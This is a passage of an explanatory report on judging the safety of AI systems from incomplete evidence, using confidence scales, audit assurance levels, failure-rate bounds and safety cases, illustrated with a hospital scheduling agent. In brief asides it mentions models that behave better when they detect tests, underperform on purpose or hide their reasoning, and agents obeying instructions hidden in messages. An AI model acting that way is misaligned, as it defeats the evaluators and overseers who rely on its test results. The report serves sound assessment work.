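Experts for the Future of Life Institute gave each company letter grades in six areas, using public information and the company's survey answers. The overall score is the average of the six grades, with an A counting as 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

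The Institute's published method has no fixed rule for undisclosed practices and no fixed weights within an area. The Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. Its experts treated missing evidence differently when they graded governance at companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

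The Institute also leaves some subjects out of every company's grade. It does not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. This treats companies equally, but a subject that no company discloses anything about cannot lower anyone's grade.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, though the gap between fifth and sixth was only 0.01 points. Companies with little safety work may have had little to report. Not answering may also have lowered a company's grade, because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators and the experts had less evidence about companies that didn't.

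Both explanations could apply to xAI. According to Fortune (2025), five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition. xAI was one of them, and the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet on outside testing relied on its answers. xAI said that unnamed outside evaluators had worked for more than five weeks with a version of its model that did not refuse requests. In 2026 xAI did not answer the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The experts had other reasons for low grades, including weak tests of dangerous capabilities and reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. The published grades do not show how much of the fall came from the missing survey.

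Of the six areas, only current harms focuses on demonstrated outcomes, such as benchmark results and incidents. Information sharing measures disclosure directly. The other four cover what companies do about risk, which outsiders mostly have to judge from what the companies publish or report. An F can therefore mean either that the experts found poor practice or that they found almost no evidence.

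#### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each agent and used different labels for different kinds of absence. "None found" means they found no public information, "None" means they confirmed that the item does not exist, and "Not applicable" means the question does not fit the product. Readers can then choose how to score each kind, which they could not do if a rater had already scored all three as zero.

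For example, the researchers found documented outside testing for three of the 30 agents and no information about it for 23. Reporting that only three agents had undergone outside tests would count every missing answer as a failure. If outsiders had privately tested all 23, the total would be at least 26. The index supports the conclusion that developers publish very little about outside testing, but it provides hardly any evidence of how much takes place.

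The researchers did not test the agents themselves. They recorded facts about each agent, not about the AI model inside it, so an agent built on a thoroughly tested model could still have empty safety fields. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies came with a published safety framework, but the researchers caution that the others may follow safety standards without publicly documenting it.

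Information was also missing from more of the safety fields for business agents (66%) than for chat agents (44%). An assessor who filled in a scheduling agent's missing answers by comparing it with other business agents would therefore have far less published evidence to draw on than if she compared it with chat agents.

### Should silence score zero?

The main objection to scoring missing answers as zero is that a company that tests its systems carefully but publishes nothing gets the same mark as one that never tested. The rule is especially hard on small companies without staff to write reports. It may also disadvantage companies whose regulators expect something other than public commitments. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute gives its experts a summary of Chinese regulation, and suggests that this regulation may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary safety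 commitments.

Supporters reply that outsiders cannot rely on work they cannot see, and that a zero gives companies a reason to publish it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers some evidence of this. In 2024 its researchers let companies submit information that had not been public, and companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The average score rose from 37 the year before to 58, on the same 100 indicators. The index may have had a similar effect on disclosures about protecting models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, and Wan and colleagues credit some of the improvement to disclosures made for the index.

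A zero for missing answers puts pressure on a silent company only if the rater is willing to score it without its help. The number of companies that submitted reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. Some of those that did not take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score, so refusing did them no visible harm. xAI and Anthropic did not submit reports either, but the researchers scored them from public sources.

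Giving no points for missing answers is right for an index that measures disclosure. A company with excellent but unpublished practices discloses little, so a low score is accurate. This scoring also gives companies a reason to publish bad results, since these earn points too.

The objection is stronger for a safety score, because the hospital's board would take a zero to mean that the agent failed a requirement when nobody knows whether it did. The reply about incentives is also weaker here, because a vendor with a bad result scores zero whether or not it publishes. The rule would encourage vendors to publish only good results.

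The hospital can still reward openness without mixing it into the safety score. It could report the safety bounds of 50% to 90% and separately record that the vendor left three gaps it could have closed. It could also require the missing answers as a condition of the sale, which would put more pressure on the vendor than a low mark in a report that only the board will read.

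## Expressing confidence in words and levels

The bounds of 50% to 90% don't reflect how certain the assessor is about each of the five requirements marked as met. She may have tested one forty times and relied on a vendor's document for another. To show the board how firm each finding is, she needs a confidence scale, and she can borrow from those built by climate scientists, medical reviewers, intelligence analysts and auditors.

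### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, summarises climate research for governments. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask IPCC authors to rate the evidence and agreement for each finding. They rate evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". The two scales form a grid of nine boxes, in which confidence increases towards robust evidence and high agreement.

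Each team then chooses one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula converts a box into a level, so two teams could give the same box different levels. Each team must therefore write a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how it judged the evidence and the agreement. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only those two judgments and assigns no level.

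A separate likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome. For example, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. The IPCC's previous guidance also attached numbers to the confidence levels, but the 2010 version removed them and warns against reading confidence as a probability.

The hospital example shows why confidence and probability need to be separate. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. The assessor might be tempted to write "50%" for the chance that the agent obeys hidden instructions simply because she knows nothing about it. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, and that they should normally give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high.

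Two of the IPCC's working rules would also help an AI assessor. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so each author can write down a judgment before the discussion starts. When one finding depends on another, authors should grade each separately. An assessor could do this with METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, grading OpenAI's statements separately from the reasoning that leads from them to the conclusion, because the reasoning may deserve more confidence than the statements.

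The agreement part of the grid is harder to apply to AI assessments. Climate authors can compare many independent studies, while the hospital's assessor often has only one test. Unless other hospitals have tried the agent, she has no other results to compare with her own.

### Reasons for downgrading in medicine

Medical reviewers commonly use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works for Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical research. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from other studies usually starts at low, but reviewers can raise the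 rating if, for example, the effect is very large.

Reviewers then look for five problems, all of which have counterparts in an AI assessment. A serious problem lowers the grade by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two.

| Reason for downgrading | In medicine | At the hospital (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The people measuring the result knew who had received the treatment | The vendor ran the test and reported its own result |
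| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | The agent passes a test one day and fails it the next |
| Indirectness | The trials covered a different group of patients | The load test covers version 2.4 |
| Imprecision | Too few patients took part | The trial had twenty bookings |
| Publication bias | Trials with unwelcome results may never have appeared | The vendor shares some test results and refuses others |

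Reviewers grade each outcome separately and explain any downgrade in a note. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots is graded "high" and comes from nine studies with 2,637 participants. The evidence that they reduce swelling is graded "low" because the researchers had not validated their measure of swelling or blinded the measurements. A single grade for stockings would have hidden this difference, and one for the scheduling agent would hide which requirements were tested and which were accepted without testing.

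The grade also affects the wording. In a second example, about giving children probiotics alongside antibiotics, the evidence for children under five is "moderate", so the table states that probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea. For older children the evidence is "low", so the table uses "may" instead. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) explains that at "low" the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and at "very low" it is likely to be.

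The probiotics table also shows how reviewers can handle unreported results. Only 11 of the 16 trials reported side effects. The reviewers took this as a sign of selective reporting and lowered the grade for that outcome, but they did not assume that the other five trials had found harm. Similarly, an assessor can respond to a vendor's refusal by lowering her confidence without recording a failure.

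GRADE depends on a ranking of study designs that medicine took decades to develop. AI assessment has no accepted starting point equivalent to the randomised trial, so anyone who adapts GRADE has to choose one and defend it.

### Confidence and likelihood in US intelligence

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, analysts may base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. A source can be weak because it is old or because someone may be using it to deceive.

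The directive requires analysts to explain what makes them uncertain and how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they also name the developments that would change their minds. The hospital's assessor could do this in one line: "We would raise our confidence if the vendor repeated the load test on version 3.1." The directive does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, or specify how many steps each weakness should lower it.

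Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. If a report says "We have low confidence that the agent is unlikely to obey hidden instructions", a hurried board member could think the risk is low, or that the agent probably does obey such instructions. Two sentences are clearer: "The agent is unlikely to obey hidden instructions. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because we tried only five attacks."

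ODNI also defines its likelihood terms differently from the IPCC, even where the words are the same.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate author. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a climate author can correctly call a 95% chance "likely", but an analyst cannot. An assessor who borrows one of these scales needs to name it and give the percentage range for each term.

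### How readers interpret the words

Readers may misunderstand the terms even when definitions are provided. In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers differed considerably from the IPCC's definitions, even when participants had those definitions available, and varied with participants' existing views on climate change.

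In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a larger study, with 25 samples of people from 24 countries, who read the sentences in 17 languages. Readers again placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, understanding "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers came closer to the official definitions when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

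Such a misunderstanding could matter to the hospital. Suppose the assessor writes that a hidden instruction is "very unlikely" to work, meaning a chance of 10% at most, but a board member reads it as 25%. Out of 1,000 malicious messages, the board member would expect 250 to succeed, while the assessor meant no more than 100. Putting the number beside the term, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", might prevent the error, though a definition in an appendix probably would not.

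Confidence levels have no agreed numerical values, and the nearest substitute is a short reason for the level. If an assessor writes only "low confidence", readers have to guess what is wrong with the evidence. Adding "because the test covers last year's version" identifies the problem.

### Limited and reasonable assurance in auditing

An auditor's level of assurance differs from these grades because the client and the auditor choose it before the work begins. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out two levels for work other than audits of financial accounts.

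For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work. The auditor may ask staff more questions, examine fewer items, and do little or no testing of the company's internal controls. The auditor then reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to readers.

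At the hospital, the two conclusions might read:

- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the agent logs every change to a booking."
- Limited assurance: "Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the agent fails to log changes."

The limited version has the same weakness as "we found none", since it could follow a careful search or a brief one. IAASB acknowledges that limited assurance can range from a level that raises readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" to one just below reasonable assurance. The auditor must therefore summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

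If evidence is missing in a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. The auditor cannot switch to limited assurance because of the gap, so the client does not unknowingly receive less assurance than it paid for.

Readers may still expect too much from limited assurance, the lower level. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) notes that most jurisdictions introducing compulsory checks on sustainability reports are starting with limited assurance and plan to move to reasonable assurance later. Investors are used to audited accounts, which carry reasonable assurance, and may assume that a checked sustainability report is just as reliable. Readers could make the same mistake when an AI system is described as "audited".

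### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues expand the auditors' two levels to four for frontier AI companies. At each higher level, auditors have deeper access, take less on trust and are harder to deceive.

| Level | Time and access | Treatment of company statements | Resistance to deception | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, plus some internal information | Auditors take them largely at face value | Cannot detect intentional concealment | Achievable |
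| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Auditors use them as a guide but rely mainly on direct evidence | Can expose selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine any process | Auditors directly verify every material part of the company's safety argument | Can expose most concealment, but not the most sophisticated | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
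| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Auditors continuously check the assumptions behind key safety claims | Designed to withstand determined cheating by a well-resourced company | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

The first two levels differ mainly in the evidence behind the conclusion. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-2 auditors also check that they are examining the model the company has deployed, but they still assume that the parts they did not sample resemble the parts they did.

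An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. Auditors would account for the company's computing power, for example, so that it could not easily hide a large training run. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think a reader who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They base AAL-4 on how arms-control treaties are verified, and suggest that governments might need it to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

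They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on significant investment starting soon, so they are more hopes than forecasts.

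METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembles AAL-1, since METR assumed that OpenAI's statements were true. Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI are closer in length to an AAL-2 assessment. But Apollo examines only agreed claims, a much narrower scope than the company-wide view that Brundage and colleagues want.

### A level for the checking and a grade for each conclusion

Brundage and colleagues define a level of assurance as how confident the auditor is in the conclusions, but in practice their four levels differ in the amount and kind of checking. It is clearer to use "level of assurance" for the checking and "confidence" for how well the evidence supports a given conclusion, because one can be high while the other is low.

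An AAL-1 auditor who watches a model write a working attack can be very confident that the model is able to do so, and years of access would add little to that confidence. An AAL-3 auditor may have low confidence that the same model never underperforms on purpose if the available tests for this are weak. Confidence can also vary within one audit. After several months at AAL-2, an auditor who has read the company's records might be highly confident that it followed its release procedure but unsure whether the model hides its reasoning.

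If the auditor reported only "AAL-2", readers might assume that every conclusion was moderately reliable. The auditing standard ISAE 3000 partly solves this by letting an auditor give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, each with its own level of assurance. An AI assessor can go further by stating the AAL once, in the scope statement, and then grading each conclusion.

For the hospital, the scope statement already covers the checking, which is AAL-1 at most by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. The board still lacks a grade for each of the ten requirements.

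### An illustrative scale for the hospital

The following scale is an illustration and not an established standard. It borrows GRADE's method of starting high and moving down for stated reasons. A conclusion starts at "high" and drops one step for each of these problems:

- The evidence comes from the vendor, and the assessor has not checked it.
- It concerns another version of the agent or different conditions of use.
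- The test was too small to reveal a fault that would matter.
- Results conflict, or the vendor appears to have chosen which ones to share.

| Step | Condition | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| High | No problem applies | "We have high confidence that the agent stops when staff switch it off. We switched off version 3.1 forty times during different tasks, and it stopped every time." |
| Moderate | One problem applies | "We have moderate confidence that the agent opens only the records it needs. The finding depends on the vendor's security report, which we read but did not check." |
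| Low | Two problems apply | "We have low confidence that bookings stay correct when the system is busy. The vendor ran the only load test, and it covers version 2.4." |
| No conclusion | Three or more problems apply, or the evidence favours neither answer | "We cannot say whether the agent resists hidden instructions. The vendor refused to share its results, and we ran no test." |

The hospital also has to decide how these grades affect the score. Suppose it counts a requirement as met only if confidence is moderate or high. The load test then remains among the four unanswered requirements. If the assessor checked the vendor's list of software changes and found that nothing affecting bookings had changed, the version number would no longer be a problem, and confidence would rise to moderate. The agent would then count as meeting six requirements, which would raise the lower bound from 50%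 to 60%.

A confidence grade can apply to a finding that the system fails a requirement as well as to a finding that it meets one. The agent does not meet the requirement about restoring the previous day's schedule, and the assessor can be highly confident of this if she has tried to restore it and found no way to do so. "High confidence" in the report is therefore not always good news for the vendor, which is another reason to write out the conclusion in full.

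The grade also depends on how the assessor words the claim. The trial of twenty bookings cannot show whether patients who write poor English wait two days longer, so she can give no conclusion on that claim. It is quite good evidence, though, that they do not wait three weeks longer. But the board did not ask about three weeks, and an assessor could raise any grade by making the claim weak enough. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for findings general enough to reflect the evidence but not so general that they lose their meaning. Fixing the ten requirements in advance gives the hospital some protection against weakened claims.

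### How far trained raters agree

A scale is of little use if two assessors give the same evidence different grades. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain* reviews a treatment that passes electric current through a needle. Its raters agreed on 94% of their judgments about the quality of evidence, with a kappa of 0.85, which implies that they would have agreed on about 60% by chance. The team's written rules for turning the number and seriousness of problems into a grade probably helped the raters agree.

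Agreement can vary within one team. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* reports GRADE kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00 for three pairs of reviewers. The weakest pair was well below the average of 0.75. If chance agreement for that pair was also 60%, the two reviewers disagreed on one grade in five.

Training makes a large difference to at least one part of the process, judging the risk of bias in a trial. *Effect of standardized training* compared inexperienced raters given standardised training with others given minimal training. Kappas for agreement within pairs of raters ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 after standardised training and from 0.00 to 0.38 after minimal training.

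But people who train together may simply learn the same habits. The external reviewers in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* practised on ten trials and met regularly to align their judgments, but their ratings still agreed poorly with those of Cochrane's own reviewers. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion about the full GRADE process. Its participants completed two training exercises and then rated 16 outcomes independently, first from an overall impression and then by following GRADE.

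These studies suggest that trained colleagues can apply such a scale fairly consistently, but separate organisations may not. The hospital could ask a second member of staff to grade the ten requirements before seeing the assessor's grades. If the two disagree about the load test, it will probably be because one considers a year-old version a minor problem and the other a serious one. They can then explain the disagreement to the board. If they agree, that would not prove that another hospital means the same thing by "moderate", or that their grades are right.

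### Do scales lend authority to guesswork?

A sceptic could object that a scale makes a guess look like a measurement. If an assessor has only a vague feeling that a document is reliable, calling that feeling "moderate confidence" only makes it sound official, and readers may trust the finding more than they should.

The US National Intelligence University (NIU) lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among the intelligence estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. The analysis was wrong, and the search after the 2003 invasion found none of the weapons. The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require agencies to evaluate how analysts express uncertainty. Directive 203 followed in 2007 and required analysts to explain the basis for each level of confidence.

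Explanations are also the best answer to the sceptic. The vendor, the board or another assessor can confirm within minutes that the load test covered version 2.4, whereas nobody can check whether "low" is the right word for it. They can also argue that version 2.4 handled bookings the same way. With a fixed list of reasons, an assessor who wants to please a vendor has to leave out a problem that others may notice, rather than just choose a more favourable word.

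This answer works less well for high grades. In GRADE, reviewers must explain every grade below "high", but a "high" grade may need no explanation because it means they found no serious problem. Yet a mistaken "high" is the most dangerous error, since readers have little reason to look further. Schünemann and colleagues recommend an explanation when others might question a decision not to downgrade. An AI assessor should go further and explain every "high" grade by describing the check and the fault it would have exposed, as in the sentence about switching off the agent forty times.

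Giving reasons for a grade still leaves some guesswork. Someone chose to lower the confidence grade by one step for each problem, and a different rule would produce different grades from the same facts. The hospital can test its rule only by recording the grades and comparing them with what happens after it installs the agent. If faults later appear in a third of the requirements that it marked as met with high confidence, its grading was too generous, even if the reasons looked good at the time.

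## Calculating confidence from partial evidence

The hospital cannot work out from a grade such as "moderate" how many wrong bookings to expect. If an assessor has counted something, such as the tests she ran or the share of the agent's work they covered, she can calculate a limit on the failure rate. She can also calculate how much an unverified assumption weakens a conclusion. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but finding numbers reliable enough to use in it is hard.

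### Tests that find no failures

Suppose the assessor makes 300 test bookings and the agent gets every one right. It may still make mistakes, because 300 tests can miss a rare fault. If the agent fails with probability p on each booking, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. She looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

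When an evaluator runs 300 independent tests of an agent and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. If the agent failed more often than that, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a 99% bound, she replaces the 3 with 4.6.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 99% upper bound |
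|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The top row covers the forty times the assessor switched the agent off. She reported high confidence that it stops, but forty trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 14. Her evidence supports "it normally stops" much better than "it always stops". Even the 1% bound from the 300 test bookings may be too weak for a busy hospital, since 1% of 50,000 bookings a year is 500 wrong appointments. If one of the test bookings had failed, the 95% bound would have risen to about 1.6%.

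*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 demands without failing. This supports 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but only if the testers notice every failure and the tests include each type of demand in the same proportion as real use.

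The tests must also be independent. If the assessor sends ten slightly reworded versions of each of 30 messages, she may have little more evidence than 30 tests would give her, and the bound for 30 tests is about 10%.

The rule also does not work against an attacker. Someone who hides instructions in a patient's message does not choose messages at random but looks for one that works and sends it again, so 300 harmless results are weak evidence about the next attack. A model that detects tests and behaves better during them causes a similar problem, because its test results no longer represent its ordinary behaviour.

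### Tests that cover only part of the use

Now suppose all 300 test bookings were for follow-up appointments, which make up 60% of the agent's work. The assessor knows nothing about the other 40%, so in the worst case the agent fails every time there:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 100% = 40.6%

The upper bound has risen from 1% to about 41%. Even a million more clean tests of follow-up appointments would lower it only to 40%.

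If she had drawn the 300 tests at random from all the agent's work, the bound would have been 1%. The hospital could also limit the agent to follow-up appointments, so that the 1% bound applies to everything it does. Alternatively, she could assume that the agent fails on no more than 10% of the untested work. This lowers the bound to 4.6%, but she must then state and defend that assumption.

The 41% is the worst case the tests leave possible. It assumes that the agent fails on every untested booking, which nobody seriously expects, so a board that read it as a forecast would be far too pessimistic.

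### A conclusion that depends on an unverified assumption

The vendor's engineer said that nothing affecting bookings had changed since version 2.4, the version in last year's load test. Call this assumption A, and call C the conclusion that bookings stay correct when the system is busy. The probability of C has two parts:

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the assessor thinks the engineer is 80% likely to be right, and that C is 95% likely if he is. The case where he is right contributes 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 to the probability of C. If he is wrong, she has no idea whether the agent copes, so the remaining 20% could contribute anything from 0 to 0.20. The probability of C is therefore between 76% and 96%.

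A conclusion can be true even if an assumption behind it is false. The new version might handle a busy Monday well despite the changes, but people often ignore this possibility and report only the 76%.

The assessor can raise the lower limit by checking the assumption. Suppose she picks 20 software changes at random from the vendor's list and finds none that affect bookings. How far the limit rises depends on how many changes would affect bookings if the engineer were wrong. If one in ten would, she would have had only a 12% chance of missing them all. By Bayes' rule, her probability for A then rises from 80% to 97%, and the lower limit for C rises to 92%. If only one in a hundred would, she would probably have missed them anyway, and the lower limit rises only to 79%.

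### How doubts add up

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on five assumptions, and many assessments depend on more. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of five assumptions, each has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of these chances, 25%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 75%.

The exact figure depends on whether the doubts tend to come true together.

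| How the doubts are related | All five true, if each is 95% likely | All five true, if each is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can come true | 75% | 0% |
| They are independent | 77% | 33% |
| They all come true together or not at all | 95% | 80% |

A dishonest developer might give false answers to all five questions, and that case would be closer to the bottom row. Separate honest mistakes by different departments would be closer to the middle row. An assessor who cannot tell which case applies should use the top row, because adding the doubts gives a lower limit on confidence that holds however the doubts are related. Multiplying the probabilities is safe only if she has reason to think the doubts are independent.

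The right-hand column shows how quickly an argument can weaken. If five assumptions each have an 80% chance of being true, the doubts add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum chance that all five are true is zero. To be at least 95% sure of all five by adding doubts, an assessor would need to be 99% sure of each.

### High confidence in a very low failure rate

Engineers sometimes argue from a strong claim to a weaker one. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands may feel safe telling everyone to assume it fails once in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues asked whether this margin is enough.

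Let y be the claimed limit on the failure probability and x the expert's doubt that the claim is true. The worst case that fits this judgment has two parts. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the system fails as often as the claim allows, which is y. With probability x the claim is false, and the system fails every time. The expected failure probability is therefore at most:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

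For the expert above, x is 0.01 and y is 0.00001, so the result is just over 0.01, or one failure in 100 demands. This is ten times worse than the figure of one in 1,000, which was meant to be cautious. Almost all of the result comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming a lower failure rate would barely change it. Likewise, the untested 40% of the scheduling agent's work accounts for most of its result. With x = 0.4 and y = 0.01, the formula gives the same 40.6%.

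Regulators met this problem in the early 1990s when they licensed Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with software designed to shut it down safely. The software originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that a limit of once in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because the plant had a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted that figure.

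Bishop and colleagues recall that people at one stage seemed to treat one in 1,000 as certain because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000. By the formula, that step requires more than 99.9% confidence in the one-in-10,000 figure (a doubt below 0.09%), but nobody had stated how confident they were. Later tests that represented real operation supported the regulators' one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence, so it was probably sound even though this argument for it was weak.

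Strigini (2023) explains in workshop slides that after enough safe operation, even a system from the "unlucky 10%" with a wrong safety argument cannot be very bad. For example, suppose an expert is 90% sure that a system never fails. Before it runs, the worst-case expected failure probability is 10%. After 1,000 demands without a failure, a system that fails often would almost certainly have failed by then, while one that fails very rarely adds little to the expected failure probability. The worst case is now a failure rate of about one in 1,000, which gives an expected failure probability of about one in 25,000.

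This helps with scheduling errors, which staff can correct while the hospital gathers experience. It helps much less when the first failure could be a disaster, because somebody has to accept the risk during the early demands. The count may also have to restart when the developer changes the model. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong an advance assessment can be.

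### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, separates ignorance from evidence against a claim. An assessor splits a total weight of 1 into weight for the claim, weight against it and weight assigned to neither. "Belief" is the weight for the claim, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the weight against it.

If she gives the old load test a weight of 0.5 in favour of the agent and a complaint from another hospital a weight of 0.1 against it, belief is 0.5 and plausibility is 0.9. The gap of 0.4 represents what she does not know, like the gap between the bounds on the agent's rating, which comes from four unanswered requirements. A single probability, such as the midpoint of 0.7, would not show this gap.

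However, combining sources can produce strange results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which two experts almost completely disagree. In a version about a booking fault, one expert gives 99% of the weight to a software error and 1% to the network, while the other gives 99% to a staff mistake and 1% to the network. The standard rule discards every combination in which they conflict. Only the network remains, so the rule gives it 100% of the weight, although both experts thought it was very unlikely to be the cause.

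### Defeaters and residual doubt in Assurance 2.0

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries often write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several AI developers and government institutes are interested in writing safety cases for AI. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a strict method for building and checking these cases, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020) presents it as a way to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

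The method has three stages. In the first, whoever writes the case connects the evidence to the main claim through small logical steps and writes down the side-claims each step needs. At the hospital, the step from last year's load test to a claim about this year's agent needs the side-claim that nothing relevant has changed.

They then look for defeaters, which are reasons that part of the argument may be wrong. A defeater can contradict a claim, as when another hospital reports double bookings under heavy load. It can cast doubt on the evidence, as when the vendor's test log turns out to be incomplete. It can also mean that the evidence no longer supports the claim, as when the booking code has changed since version 2.4.

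Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the main one. If the defeater is wrong, the argument stands; otherwise, the developer has to change the system or the argument.

Any minor doubts that remain go to the third stage, where the authors assess the risk each one poses and someone decides whether to accept it. No one may calculate a probability for the main claim until this stage is complete, so a high probability cannot hide a broken argument.

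### Assurance 2.0 applied to frontier AI

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a template for arguing that a model could not help people carry out damaging cyberattacks. They worked through one claim in it, that a company would discover a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The company would have one day to detect the attack, five to update its safety case and one to shut the model down.

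This small part needed seven judgments, three about evidence and four about side-claims. The researchers gave them illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. The doubts (100% minus each probability) added up to 150%, so the lower limit on confidence was zero. Multiplying the probabilities gave 17%. To reach 95% by either method, each judgment would need a probability of about 99.3%, and a full safety case contains far more judgments.

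Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such certainty when a claim depends on future behaviour, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. The calculation also gives a lower score to a careful author who spells out more assumptions than to a careless one who leaves them unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust for this by hand, but the adjustment is another subjective number.

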